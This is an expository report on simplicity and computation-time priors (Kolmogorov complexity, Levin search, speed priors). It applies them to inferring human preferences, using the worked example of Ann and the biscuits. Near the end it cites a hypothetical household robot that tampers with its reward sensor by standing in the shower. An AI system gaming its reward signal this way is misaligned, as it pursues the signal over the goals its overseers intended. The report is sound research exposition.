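# Simplicity and computation-time priors for inferring human preferences from behaviour

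## What has to be inferred from behaviour, and what does a prior contribute?

A simplicity prior gives a higher starting probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A computation-time prior also lowers the probability of hypotheses that take longer to run as programs. Both belong to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. Mathematicians first developed simplicity priors to predict what comes next in a stream of data. Some artificial intelligence researchers have since asked whether the same priors could help infer a person's preferences from their behaviour.

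Economists using Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1940s, infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. This assumption is often good enough. But people also forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, so failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. An observer who allows for mistakes has to infer both what people want and what mistakes they make from the same behaviour.

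### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise the problem. At each moment a person is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for what the person does in every state. (A state can include the whole history, so a policy may depend on the past.) A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each state, here between −1 and 1, by how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, is the process, including its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function form a *planner-reward pair*, or a decomposition of the policy, if together they produce the observed policy, so that p(R) = π. The observer can see π and wants to know R, but cannot infer R from π without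 assuming something about p.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R by machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the system finds behaviour that earns it, whereas the inverse problem is to find the reward from the behaviour. Researchers want the reward because a system that only copied a person could not outperform that person, and because a reward function usually carries over to new surroundings better than a record of actions does. Most methods fix the planner in advance. The earliest, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, assumes that the person acts optimally and looks for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods mostly assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the person chooses each action with a probability proportional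 to the exponential of its value. Slightly worse actions are then only a little less common than good ones, and terrible actions are rare.

Noisy rationality fits human data better than perfect rationality, but it models mistakes as random, and human mistakes have patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the inference goes wrong when somebody repeatedly makes the same mistake.

### Three accounts of Ann

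In an invented example, Ann refuses biscuits by day and eats them at night. There are only two states, day and night, with a biscuit on the table in each, and two actions, eating and refusing.

Noisy rationality gives odd results here. Suppose refusing has value 0 and eating has the same value v at every hour, so that Ann eats with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). After thirty daytime refusals and thirty night-time biscuits, the best fit is v = 0, which implies that Ann does not care about biscuits either way. If v can vary with the hour, the best fit is a strong dislike by day and a strong liking at night. Neither result allows for the possibility that Ann regularly does something she would rather not do.

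People who know Ann might offer any of the following accounts, each of which is a planner-reward pair.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter with weak evenings | Refusing scores 1 and eating −1, at every hour | Takes the best-scoring action by day and the worst-scoring one at night | Refuses | Eats |
| Biscuit lover with a daytime rule | Eating scores 1 and refusing −1, at every hour | Takes the best-scoring action at night; refuses by day whatever the scores | Refuses | Eats |
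| Creature of habit | Everything scores 0 | Refuses by day and eats at night whatever the scores | Refuses | Eats |

The last two columns are the same in every row, but a helpful friend should act very differently in each case. A friend of the dieter would lock the tin at dusk, a friend of the biscuit lover would bring some round at lunchtime, and a friend of the creature of habit would have no reason to do either.

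Watching Ann more closely would not settle which account is right. Suppose that at noon she buys a tin with a time lock. That looks like a dieter protecting herself, but the purchase is also part of her policy, and the other accounts can explain it too. The biscuit lover's daytime rule may cover purchases, and the creature of habit may buy such tins out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

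Specialists already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged, but this is harmless because it also leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Ann's case remains however many environments the observer sees. To make this clear, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start.

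Even knowing an agent's full algorithm may not help us infer its preferences. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider throws a switch, then press a different button until the outsider throws the switch again, and so on. One can interpret the switch as coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants the original button pressed, as release from a tiresome social obligation for an agent that always wanted the other one pressed, or as a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. All three interpretations fit the algorithm exactly.

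### Why the evidence never separates them

Bayes' rule shows what is left for a prior to do. Write D for the choices observed so far. The probability of a pair after seeing D is

P(p, R | D) = P(D | p, R) × P(p, R) / P(D).

P(p, R) is the prior, the probability of the pair before any observation, and P(D | p, R) is the likelihood, the probability that the pair gives to what Ann did. To compare two accounts A and B, divide one such equation by the other, and P(D) drops out:

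P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict the same behaviour in every situation, the likelihood ratio equals 1 whatever D is, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

In a made-up example, the dieter account has a prior probability of 0.2, the biscuit-lover account 0.1, the habit account 0.3, and a fourth account, on which Ann eats every biscuit she sees, 0.4. One daytime refusal rules out the fourth account. The probabilities of the other three rise to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the dieter account is still twice as probable as the biscuit-lover account. Watching Ann for another thousand days would not change these probabilities.

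The observer still needs a prior over planners even when asking only how probable Ann's policy is under each reward function, because that probability is a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's observation that statements about what is never imply a statement about what ought to be, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

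In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives a parallel from physics, a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could change the relative probability of the two theories, but physicists can use either one and get the same predictions. The choice matters more for preferences, because someone may build a machine to act on R, and the competing accounts disagree about R. When a reader of the post asked for examples, another suggested that a person who drinks coffee every morning might prefer not to and be making some kind of mistake. By the same reasoning, a person who has never tried heroin might want it and be making a mistake by not trying it. Each story fits the behaviour, given a suitable model of the person's irrationality.

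So everything depends on P(p, R), and the observer needs some principled way to choose it.

### Measuring simplicity

The usual proposal is Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. To turn it into a prior, one needs a number for simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. With U for a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, and |q| for the length of a program q,

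K(x) = the smallest |q| such that U(q) = x.

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a few words describe it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the only way to describe it is to list the tosses. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of the first ten billion digits of pi. The digits look random to a statistician who counts frequencies, and sending them at four bits per digit would take forty billion bits. If the recipient has a computer, the sender can send a short formula instead.

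The step from lengths to probabilities goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. Feed the computer a program made by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of length |q| comes up with probability 2^(−|q|), so the probability that the computer outputs x is

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that output x.

This is the *universal prior*. In Solomonoff's original version, the sum was infinite because a program for x followed by any amount of junk still counted as a program for x. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin fixed this in the 1970s by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The sum over all programs then cannot exceed 1. Bédard also proves the coding theorem, which states that P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)) and at most a fixed multiple of it. In practice, one can therefore consider only the shortest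 program and treat each extra bit in it as halving the probability.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this prior reflects the principles of both Occam and Epicurus. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, and the prior gives every program some weight. It gives simpler programs more weight, which reflects Occam's preference for simple explanations.

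For Ann, the prior gives each pair a weight of about 2^(−K(p, R)), where K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. A simple reward function isn't enough to give a pair a high weight, because K(p, R) equals, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program for the planner plus the extra length needed to specify the reward function given that program. The creature-of-habit account has the simplest possible reward function, but its planner has to contain Ann's timetable. If Ann is instead treated as perfectly rational, the timetable goes into the reward function, as a taste for biscuits that starts after dark. In the dieter account, the reward function is a single line and the planner has to contain the evening lapse.

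### Which programming language?

K depends on the computer U, or equivalently on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length. So for any two such languages there is a constant c such that every object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most c bits. Bédard gives the example of LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

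That reassurance is much weaker for Ann. In prediction, a poor choice of language unduly favours some hypotheses at first, but evidence can correct this. No such evidence exists for choosing between pairs that predict the same behaviour. A change of language can shorten one account by c bits and lengthen another by c bits, which shifts the odds between them by a factor of up to 2^(2c). If c is only 10 bits, that factor is about a million, and the shift is permanent. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could even design a language in which the account that sensible people would accept has the one-character program "0" and every other account needs an enormous one. Simplicity would then give the right answer only because the designer had built it into the language. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, and describe what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing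 open problem.

### Why nobody can compute K

No program can calculate K for every object. The proof is based on Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen syllables. Suppose there were a program for K. We could then write a second program that goes through the strings in order, computes K for each, and outputs the first string whose complexity exceeds some number B. This second program contains the program for K, some fixed instructions, and the number B, which takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to write down. If the program for K and the instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the whole program is about 1,023 bits long. But it outputs a string that no program shorter than 2,001 bits can output. This is a contradiction, so there can be no program for K.

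One can approximate K from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has produced x. This upper bound falls whenever a shorter program produces x, but no general method can show when it has reached K, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will halt. This is one reason for using priors that penalise running time as well as length. The simplicity prior itself is best treated as an ideal that practical methods approximate.

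### Why simplicity is the natural first choice

In prediction, a preference for simplicity removes a difficulty much like Ann's. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter explain why in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). If all ways of labelling a set of items are equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, so on yes-or-no questions every method is wrong half the time on average. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

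The trouble comes from assuming that all problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter show that under Solomonoff's prior, some method has an expected error below one half. Their proof uses the simplest rule, "the answer is always yes". The prior keeps at least a fixed share of its weight on that rule however many items there are, so a method that answers yes after seeing only yeses does slightly better than chance. They rightly call this result extremely weak. They get a stronger result for a method that picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples, but only if the examples are well spread. For example, the items might be the sixteen four-bit strings, with the first bit as the correct label. A learner who sees only the eight strings that start with 0 will probably settle on "always 0" and be wrong about the other eight. If the examples are picked by coin toss, the learner will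 very probably find the true rule.

Whether the real world favours simple rules is an empirical matter, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, offer evidence that it does. Fewer than one in 500,000 of all strings of a given length can be shortened by even 20 bits, yet these researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by far more than chance would allow. They also use the universal prior to bound the error of a learned rule on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the error on n training examples by no more than

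√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the complexity of the rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to about six percentage points. A longer rule has a looser guarantee, and more data tighten it.

This good record makes simplicity the obvious thing to try on planner-reward pairs, but all of it concerns prediction. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) explains that a universal method could be one that does almost as well as someone who knew the process behind the data, or one that does almost as well as any rival method. Either way, the method's score depends only on its forecasts. Pairs that share a policy give the same forecasts, so they get the same score. The error bound above therefore cannot favour the dieter over the biscuit lover, since both yield the same rule for what Ann does next.

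*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* distinguishes two uses of Occam's razor. The first is to choose between theories that fit the data so far but may disagree later, so new evidence can correct a bad choice. For example, an observer who visits Ann only by day will reasonably conclude that she never eats biscuits, but a single evening visit can correct this. The second is to choose between theories that will always agree on the data. An observer who mistakes a dieter for a creature of habit will never see evidence of the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann tried simplicity for this second use because it assumes less about people than noisy rationality does, but is strong enough to overcome the usual no-free-lunch results. They concluded that it fails because of which pairs have the shortest programs.

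## How can a prior charge for running time as well as length?

The universal prior weights programs by length alone, so it gives two 100-bit programs the same weight even if one finishes in a second and the other takes a trillion years. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A prior that also penalizes running time must specify how many computation steps count as much as one bit of length.

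One crude option is to set a time limit. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the large body of theory that uses it. But this approach requires choosing t in advance, and it excludes a program that runs even one step over the limit. The alternative is to penalize running time gradually, so that a program loses more weight the longer it runs.

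### Levin's search and the measure Kt

Leonid Levin's penalty for length and running time comes from a method for solving puzzles. Suppose somebody wants the prime factors of a large number. A proposed answer is easy to check, and some program may find the right one quickly, but nobody knows which program. Levin's search runs every program at once and gives each a share of the computer's time that halves with every added bit of program length, so a program of l bits gets 2^(−l) of the time. Because the programs are self-delimiting, the shares add up to at most 1.

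A program that needs t steps and gets 2^(−l) of the time will finish when the search as a whole has taken T steps, where

T = t × 2^l, so that log₂ T = l + log₂ t.

The first program to print a string x is therefore the one with the lowest value of l + log₂ t. That lowest value is the *Levin complexity* of x:

Kt(x) = the smallest |q| + log₂ t such that U(q) = x within t steps.

For example, a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps finishes after 1,024,000 steps of the whole search, so its penalty is about 20 bits. An 11-bit program that takes 500 steps finishes at the same point and gets the same penalty.

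Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) compares Levin's schedule with a cruder one, in which the first program on a list gets every second step, the next gets every second remaining step, and so on. Both schedules print each string as quickly as its fastest program would on its own, up to a constant factor, but that factor can be far larger under the cruder schedule. If the list is ordered from shortest to longest, the millionth program is about 20 bits long. It gets roughly a millionth of the steps under Levin's schedule, but one step in 2^1,000,000 under the cruder one.

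Unlike K, Kt is computable. By the time the search first produces x, every program still running has used enough time that its combined score for length and time is at least as high as that of the program that finished. The search is sure to end, because a program only slightly longer than x can contain x word for word and print it. But for a thousand random bits, the search will almost certainly need something like 2^1,000 steps. Researchers suspect that no method of computing Kt is fast on every string, but Goldberg and colleagues list this as a long-standing open problem.

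### Charging for the steps themselves

The complexity theorist Eric Allender proposed a steeper measure, KT, which adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm:

KT(x) = the smallest |q| + t.

In his definition, the program has to produce any single bit of x on request, and t is the time it needs for one request. Otherwise every long string would have a high KT just because printing it takes many steps. This also suits policies, since an observer can ask what Ann would do in one state without listing what she would do in all of them. Even so, KT penalizes running time far more than Kt does, since a million steps add about 20 bits under Kt and a million bits under KT.

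### Schmidhuber's speed prior, phase by phase

Schmidhuber turned Levin's search into a prior by removing the problem to be solved. His algorithm, FAST, runs every program in phases and records the output. In phase i, it runs each program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps.

| Program length | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
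| 2 bits | – | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 3 bits | – | – | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 4 bits | – | – | – | 1 step |

Each phase restarts all the programs from the beginning. This wastes little time, because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before it.

Schmidhuber then postulates that the total prior probability of everything FAST cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the last, it should get half the probability. This gives the *speed prior*:

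S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × [the sum of 2^(−|q|) over the programs q that print x in phase i].

A program counts here if its output begins with x, because the aim is to predict how x will continue.

We can now work out the weight of a single program of length l that takes t steps. It prints x in phase i if it gets enough time, which means that 2^(i−l) is at least t, or equivalently that i is at least l + log₂ t. Let k be the first phase for which this holds. The program prints x in phase k and in every later phase, so the phases contribute

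2^(−k) + 2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + … = 2 × 2^(−k).

Because k exceeds l + log₂ t by less than one, this sum lies between 2^(−l)/t and twice that. Multiplying by the program's own factor of 2^(−l) gives a weight between 2^(−2l)/t and 2 × 2^(−2l)/t. For the 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, k is 20 and the weight is 2^(−29). *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves the corresponding result for the whole prior, that S(x) is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2|q|)/t over all programs q that print x.

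Schmidhuber also describes the prior as a game of chance, which helps show why length counts twice. A player tosses a coin until it comes up heads and, if that takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2^i steps. Whenever the computer needs another bit of program, the player tosses the coin to supply one and halves the limit. The coin produces a particular l-bit program with probability 2^(−l), which is the first penalty for length. Supplying those l bits also halves the limit l times, so for the program to run for t steps, the original limit must have been at least 2^l × t. The chance of a limit that large is roughly 2^(−l)/t, where the factor 2^(−l) is the second penalty for length.

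### A variant that charges for length once

Filan and colleagues propose a prior that removes the second charge. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its cost under Kt:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|q|)/t over all programs q that print x, where t is the time q takes.

They show that this variant keeps two properties that Schmidhuber proved for his prior. One is that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. This bound holds because the variant divides the weight of each program that prints such a string by more than t, and the undivided weights add up to at most 1.

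The other property is that much slower programs eventually stop mattering. Suppose one program takes n² steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence, while another takes n steps but is 30 bits longer. Under the variant, the slow program's weight is 2^30/n times the fast one's, so it has more weight for about the first billion symbols and less after that. Under Schmidhuber's prior the ratio is 2^60/n, and the fast program overtakes the slow one only after about a billion billion symbols.

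### How many steps is a bit worth?

In these formulas, shortening a program by one bit offsets a doubling of its running time under Kt and the variant that uses it. The same saving offsets a quadrupling under Schmidhuber's prior and one extra step under KT.

Suppose a 100-bit program that takes a million steps and a 130-bit program that takes a thousand steps print the same output. The table compares all the measures as priors by converting each penalty c into a weight of 2^(−c).

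| Measure | Cost of a program | 100 bits, 1,000,000 steps | 130 bits, 1,000 steps | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | l | 100 | 130 | About a billion to one for the short program |
| Kt | l + log₂ t | 119.9 | 140.0 | About a million to one for the short program |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 2l + log₂ t | 219.9 | 270.0 | About 10^15 to one for the short program |
| KT | l + t | 1,000,100 | 1,130 | 2^998,970 to one for the fast program |

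So Schmidhuber's prior, despite its name, favours the short slow program even more strongly than length alone does. It divides that program's advantage by a thousand for being slower, but multiplies it by a billion by counting length twice. A program that is 30 bits shorter loses its advantage under Kt only if it is about a billion times slower, and under Schmidhuber's prior only if it is about a billion billion times slower. Under KT, 30 extra steps are enough.

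The term "running-time penalty" is therefore vague without a stated rate. The rate determines how heavily the prior penalises a short but slow program, such as one that simulates a whole world, and how much it favours a degenerate pair that merely looks up what Ann does.

### How well do these priors predict?

Filan and colleagues use a bound that holds for any prior. If a sequence contains no randomness, a predictor that always picks the more probable next symbol makes at most 2 × ln(1/P(x)) errors, where P(x) is the prior probability of the sequence so far. P(x) is at least the weight of any one program that prints x, so the predictor makes few errors if any such program has a high weight.

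For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program prints a million symbols and takes n² steps to print the first n. The guarantee is at most 1,386 errors under the universal prior, 1,442 under the variant and 2,828 under Schmidhuber's prior. The penalty for time adds only about 55 errors to each of the last two figures. Schmidhuber's prior also penalizes length twice, which accounts for nearly all of its increase over the universal prior.

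But the bound can be useless when the true program is very slow. If the program takes 2^n steps to print n symbols, the time charge grows by one bit per symbol, and the bound allows more than a million errors in a million symbols. This is the main drawback of favouring fast programs. When the true process is slow, the predictor may give most of its weight to fast programs that happen to fit the data so far, and may keep replacing each one that fails with another.

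KT would have this problem even with fast programs if t stood for the time needed to print the whole sequence. Any program needs at least n steps to print n symbols, so its weight would at least halve with every symbol, falling at least as fast as that of the hypothesis that the symbols are coin tosses. A footnote by Filan and colleagues points out more generally that a prior may not predict well if its penalty grows exponentially with the length of the data. Kt avoids this because it counts only the logarithm of the running time, so n² or even n^10 steps add only a small number of bits.

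The two speed priors also differ in how they handle noise. A program that prints a record of n fair coin tosses needs about n bits just for the outcomes. The universal prior gives the record a probability of about 2^(−n), which is its true probability, and the variant comes close to this. Schmidhuber's prior counts those bits twice and gives about 2^(−2n). Filan and colleagues prove a good bound for the variant in random environments, but their method gives only a trivial one for Schmidhuber's prior. They suspect, but don't prove, that no good bound holds for it. This matters for human behaviour because Ann may eat the biscuit on seven nights out of ten with no discernible pattern.

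| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Grow with log n | Grow with log n |
| Extra loss on random data with efficiently computable probabilities | No useful bound known | At most about √(n log n) |
| Time needed to approximate the prior for any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time needed along a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

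("Polynomial time" means a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n. The extra loss is in comparison with a predictor that knows the true probabilities.)

### What it costs to compute them

The lower half of the table shows that penalising length a second time, which Schmidhuber's prior does, makes the prior much easier to approximate, although it makes prediction worse. Both methods run FAST for k phases and add up the weights of the programs that have printed x. For Schmidhuber's prior, the phases after k can add at most 2^(−k), so ten phases, or 18,434 steps, leave out less than a thousandth of the total probability. For the variant, Filan and colleagues can show only that the remainder is at most 2/(k + 1), because a huge number of long but quick programs may not have run yet. Reducing that bound to a thousandth takes 1,999 phases and more than 2^2,000 steps.

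Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time for every string. If a fast program could do this, another fast program could use it to generate a sequence by printing, at each step, the symbol that the prior makes less likely. A predictor that used the prior would then be wrong every time. But the error bounds imply that such a predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a fast program can print, so the first program cannot exist.

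Solomonoff's prior predicts every computable sequence but is itself uncomputable, so it lies outside the class of sequences it can predict. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, identifies the restriction to what is computable as the crucial idea behind universal prediction. Speed priors tighten that restriction, which makes the predictor computable, but it still lies just outside the class of sequences it can predict. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that does run in polynomial time, but its user has to fix in advance how long the hypotheses may take, and it can miss any that take longer.

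### A machine has a speed as well as a language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and its running time depends on the machine too. For instance, a Turing machine with one tape needs about N log N steps to check that a string of length N consists of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, whereas a machine with two tapes needs only about N.

Taking the logarithm of running time reduces this dependence. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that a program may run slower on a universal machine than on its original machine, by a factor of the order of log t. For a million-step program, that factor is about 20, which adds just over 4 bits to the program's Kt value but 19 million to its KT value.

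Larger differences between machines can change which program is favoured, even under Kt. In the comparison above, the 100-bit program was ahead by 20 bits. On a machine that needs the square of the original number of steps, it is ahead by only 10. On one that needs the fourth power, the 130-bit program is ahead by 10. Few sensible machines differ that much, but no theorem establishes which machine is right. The choice of length measure is no less arbitrary, since any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some description language, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

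As with the choice of language, evidence can correct predictions made with a poor choice of machine or a poor weighting of running time against length, but it can't help choose between accounts of Ann that yield the same policy. If one of these accounts takes longer to run than another, a penalty for running time permanently shifts the odds towards the faster one.

### Quick to run is not quick to find

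Goldberg and colleagues set out a theorem from 2026 on whether universal prediction could be efficient. It concerns an unknown program of s bits that prints blocks of n bits each, partly at random. The task is to predict each block to within an error of ε, except for a fraction δ of the blocks. With unlimited computing time, Solomonoff's method needs about s/(ε²δ) blocks. According to the theorem, an efficient predictor exists if time-bounded complexity can be estimated efficiently, but the predictor in the proof needs about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) blocks. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the first figure is 1,000 × s and the second is 10^11 × n²s. Goldberg and colleagues leave closing this gap as an open problem.

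The proof has to deal with *computational depth*, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe a string when the program has to be fast. The obvious way to sample possible continuations takes time exponential in the depth of everything seen so far, and that depth can be as large as s. The predictor therefore splits the past in two. It lets any program consult the distant past without penalty, and predicts only how the most recent stretch will continue. Recent stretches usually have little depth given the distant past, so the sampling is usually fast.

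But the theorem's condition is probably false. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If so, no efficient method can reliably estimate time-bounded complexity. Pseudorandom generators show why. These short, fast programs expand a short secret key into a long string that looks random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing time. The string has low Kt complexity, but an observer has no practical way to discover that. Penalising running time ensures that the favoured hypotheses are quick to run, but finding them may still be impractical.

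### Does the world favour fast programs?

Schmidhuber defends the speed prior as a true description of the world, not just a useful tool. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes every possible universe on a computer with limited resources. The Programmer would sensibly use FAST, since no other method is quicker by more than a constant factor. Observers inside these universes don't know how many phases the Programmer can run, but each phase takes twice as much computation as the last, so they should expect their own universe to come from a program that is short and fast. In a piece for Serious Science, Schmidhuber calls the speed prior a reasonable way of translating limited resources into prior probabilities.

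Schmidhuber draws two predictions from the speed prior. The first is that nothing in physics is truly random, so the moment at which a neutron decays must follow from some short, fast program that physicists have yet to discover. The second is that the chance that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n), unless its early states were much harder to compute than its later ones. He concedes that both predictions go against mainstream physics and that nobody can verify the second. The first is hard to refute, because a pattern may exist without anyone finding it.

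The argument depends heavily on the Programmer, and physics gives no independent reason to believe in one. There is also some evidence against it, since nobody knows how to simulate quantum systems in general on an ordinary computer without the time growing exponentially with the number of particles. That would be strange in a world selected for being quick to compute. One could reply that the Programmer has a quantum computer, but then the argument depends on which machine we assume.

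A prior might also make a true hypothesis impossible to accept. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes an alien with a device that, the alien claims, can answer questions no program could answer. People would give this claim a small probability, but a prior restricted to what its own formal system can describe would give it zero, whatever the device went on to do. Speed priors rule out nothing computable, but the exchange rate between running time and length determines how much evidence a slow hypothesis needs. A hypothesis that takes 2^100 steps to run starts 100 bits behind under Kt, which enough observations can overcome. Under KT it starts 2^100 bits behind, which is more evidence than any observer will collect.

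A more modest defence appeals to what the observer can use, rather than to what the world is like. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a predictor should aim to do about as well as the methods accessible to it, even if a clairvoyant method that nobody could use would do better. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, given everything the observer already has. It seems natural to extend this to time, since nobody can use a method that takes a trillion years. But this only justifies leaving a slow hypothesis out of one's calculations, not believing that it is false.

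We have a better reason to care about speed when we explain people's choices. Ann decides about the biscuit within seconds, and her brain can do only so much computation in that time. An account of her choices that requires more computation than that can't be a literal description of how she makes them. This argument doesn't assume a Great Programmer, but it supports something closer to a deadline than to any of the exchange rates above, because it counts against accounts her brain could not run but gives no reason to prefer an account that takes a thousandth of a second to one that takes a whole second.

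## Why does the simplest explanation of behaviour fail to reveal preferences?

A simplicity prior would reveal what Ann wants if the right account of her had a shorter program than all its rivals. The right account is hard to define, so this report uses the *intended pair*, which is the planner-reward pair that careful human judges would accept as a fair account of her wants and mistakes. Suppose that for Ann this is the dieter account. A *degenerate pair* also reproduces everything she does but contains no useful information about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some degenerate pairs have programs almost as short as the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. They also argue, without proof, that the intended pair's program is longer.

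### How costly could a wrong guess be?

Ann's behaviour can exclude combinations of a planner and a reward function, but it can't exclude any reward function by itself, because some planner turns each one into her policy. The same theorem also shows that any planner that can produce her policy does so for some reward function.

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how this affects a well-known experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues. A program inferred the tastes and planners of simulated people who walked around a small town choosing between doughnut shops, noodle shops and vegetarian cafés. It did fairly well, but it considered only six planners. Some modelled people who were noisily rational, some modelled people who gave in to nearby doughnuts without foreseeing it, and some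 modelled people who foresaw the temptation. Each type came with and without full knowledge of which restaurants were open. None of the six modelled a person who systematically did the opposite of what they wanted. Even with this short list, some findings had the form "either this person chooses very randomly or this person fails to foresee temptation".

A short list of planners helps only if the true planner is close to one on the list. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Hong and colleagues that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

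*Regret* measures the harm a wrong guess can do. Suppose a helper acts on Ann's behalf by following some policy π. Write V_R(π) for the total reward the helper can expect to earn if Ann's true reward function is R, and V*_R for the highest total that any policy could earn. Then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V_R(π).

A helper who knows nothing about R might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever R turns out to be. Unfortunately, every policy satisfies

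max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In other words, the worst case for any policy is at least half as bad as the worst that any policy could do.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward signals. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat Ann's policy as a similarly corrupted signal. The uncorrupted signal would be the best policy for her true reward function, and her planner corrupts it.

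The proof depends on reversing every score. If R is a possible reward function, then so is −R, and any policy that earns a total of V under R earns −V under −R. When we add the regrets of a policy π under the two reward functions, V_R(π) therefore cancels out:

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V*_R + V*_(−R).

The last term, V*_(−R), is the negative of the lowest total that any policy earns under R. The right-hand side is therefore the gap between the best and worst totals under R, which is the largest possible regret. Since the two regrets on the left add up to this gap, at least one of them is at least half the gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

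For example, suppose a friend decides on each of ten evenings whether to lock Ann's tin or leave it open. The right choice scores 1 and the wrong one −1, and Ann either wants the tin locked every evening or wants it open every evening. A friend who is wrong every time scores −10 instead of 10, a regret of 20. A friend who locks the tin on seven evenings has a regret of 6 if Ann wants it locked and 14 if she wants it open. Locking it on five evenings gives a regret of 10 either way, and no other plan has a better worst case. If Ann could want other things too, the worst case could get worse but not better.

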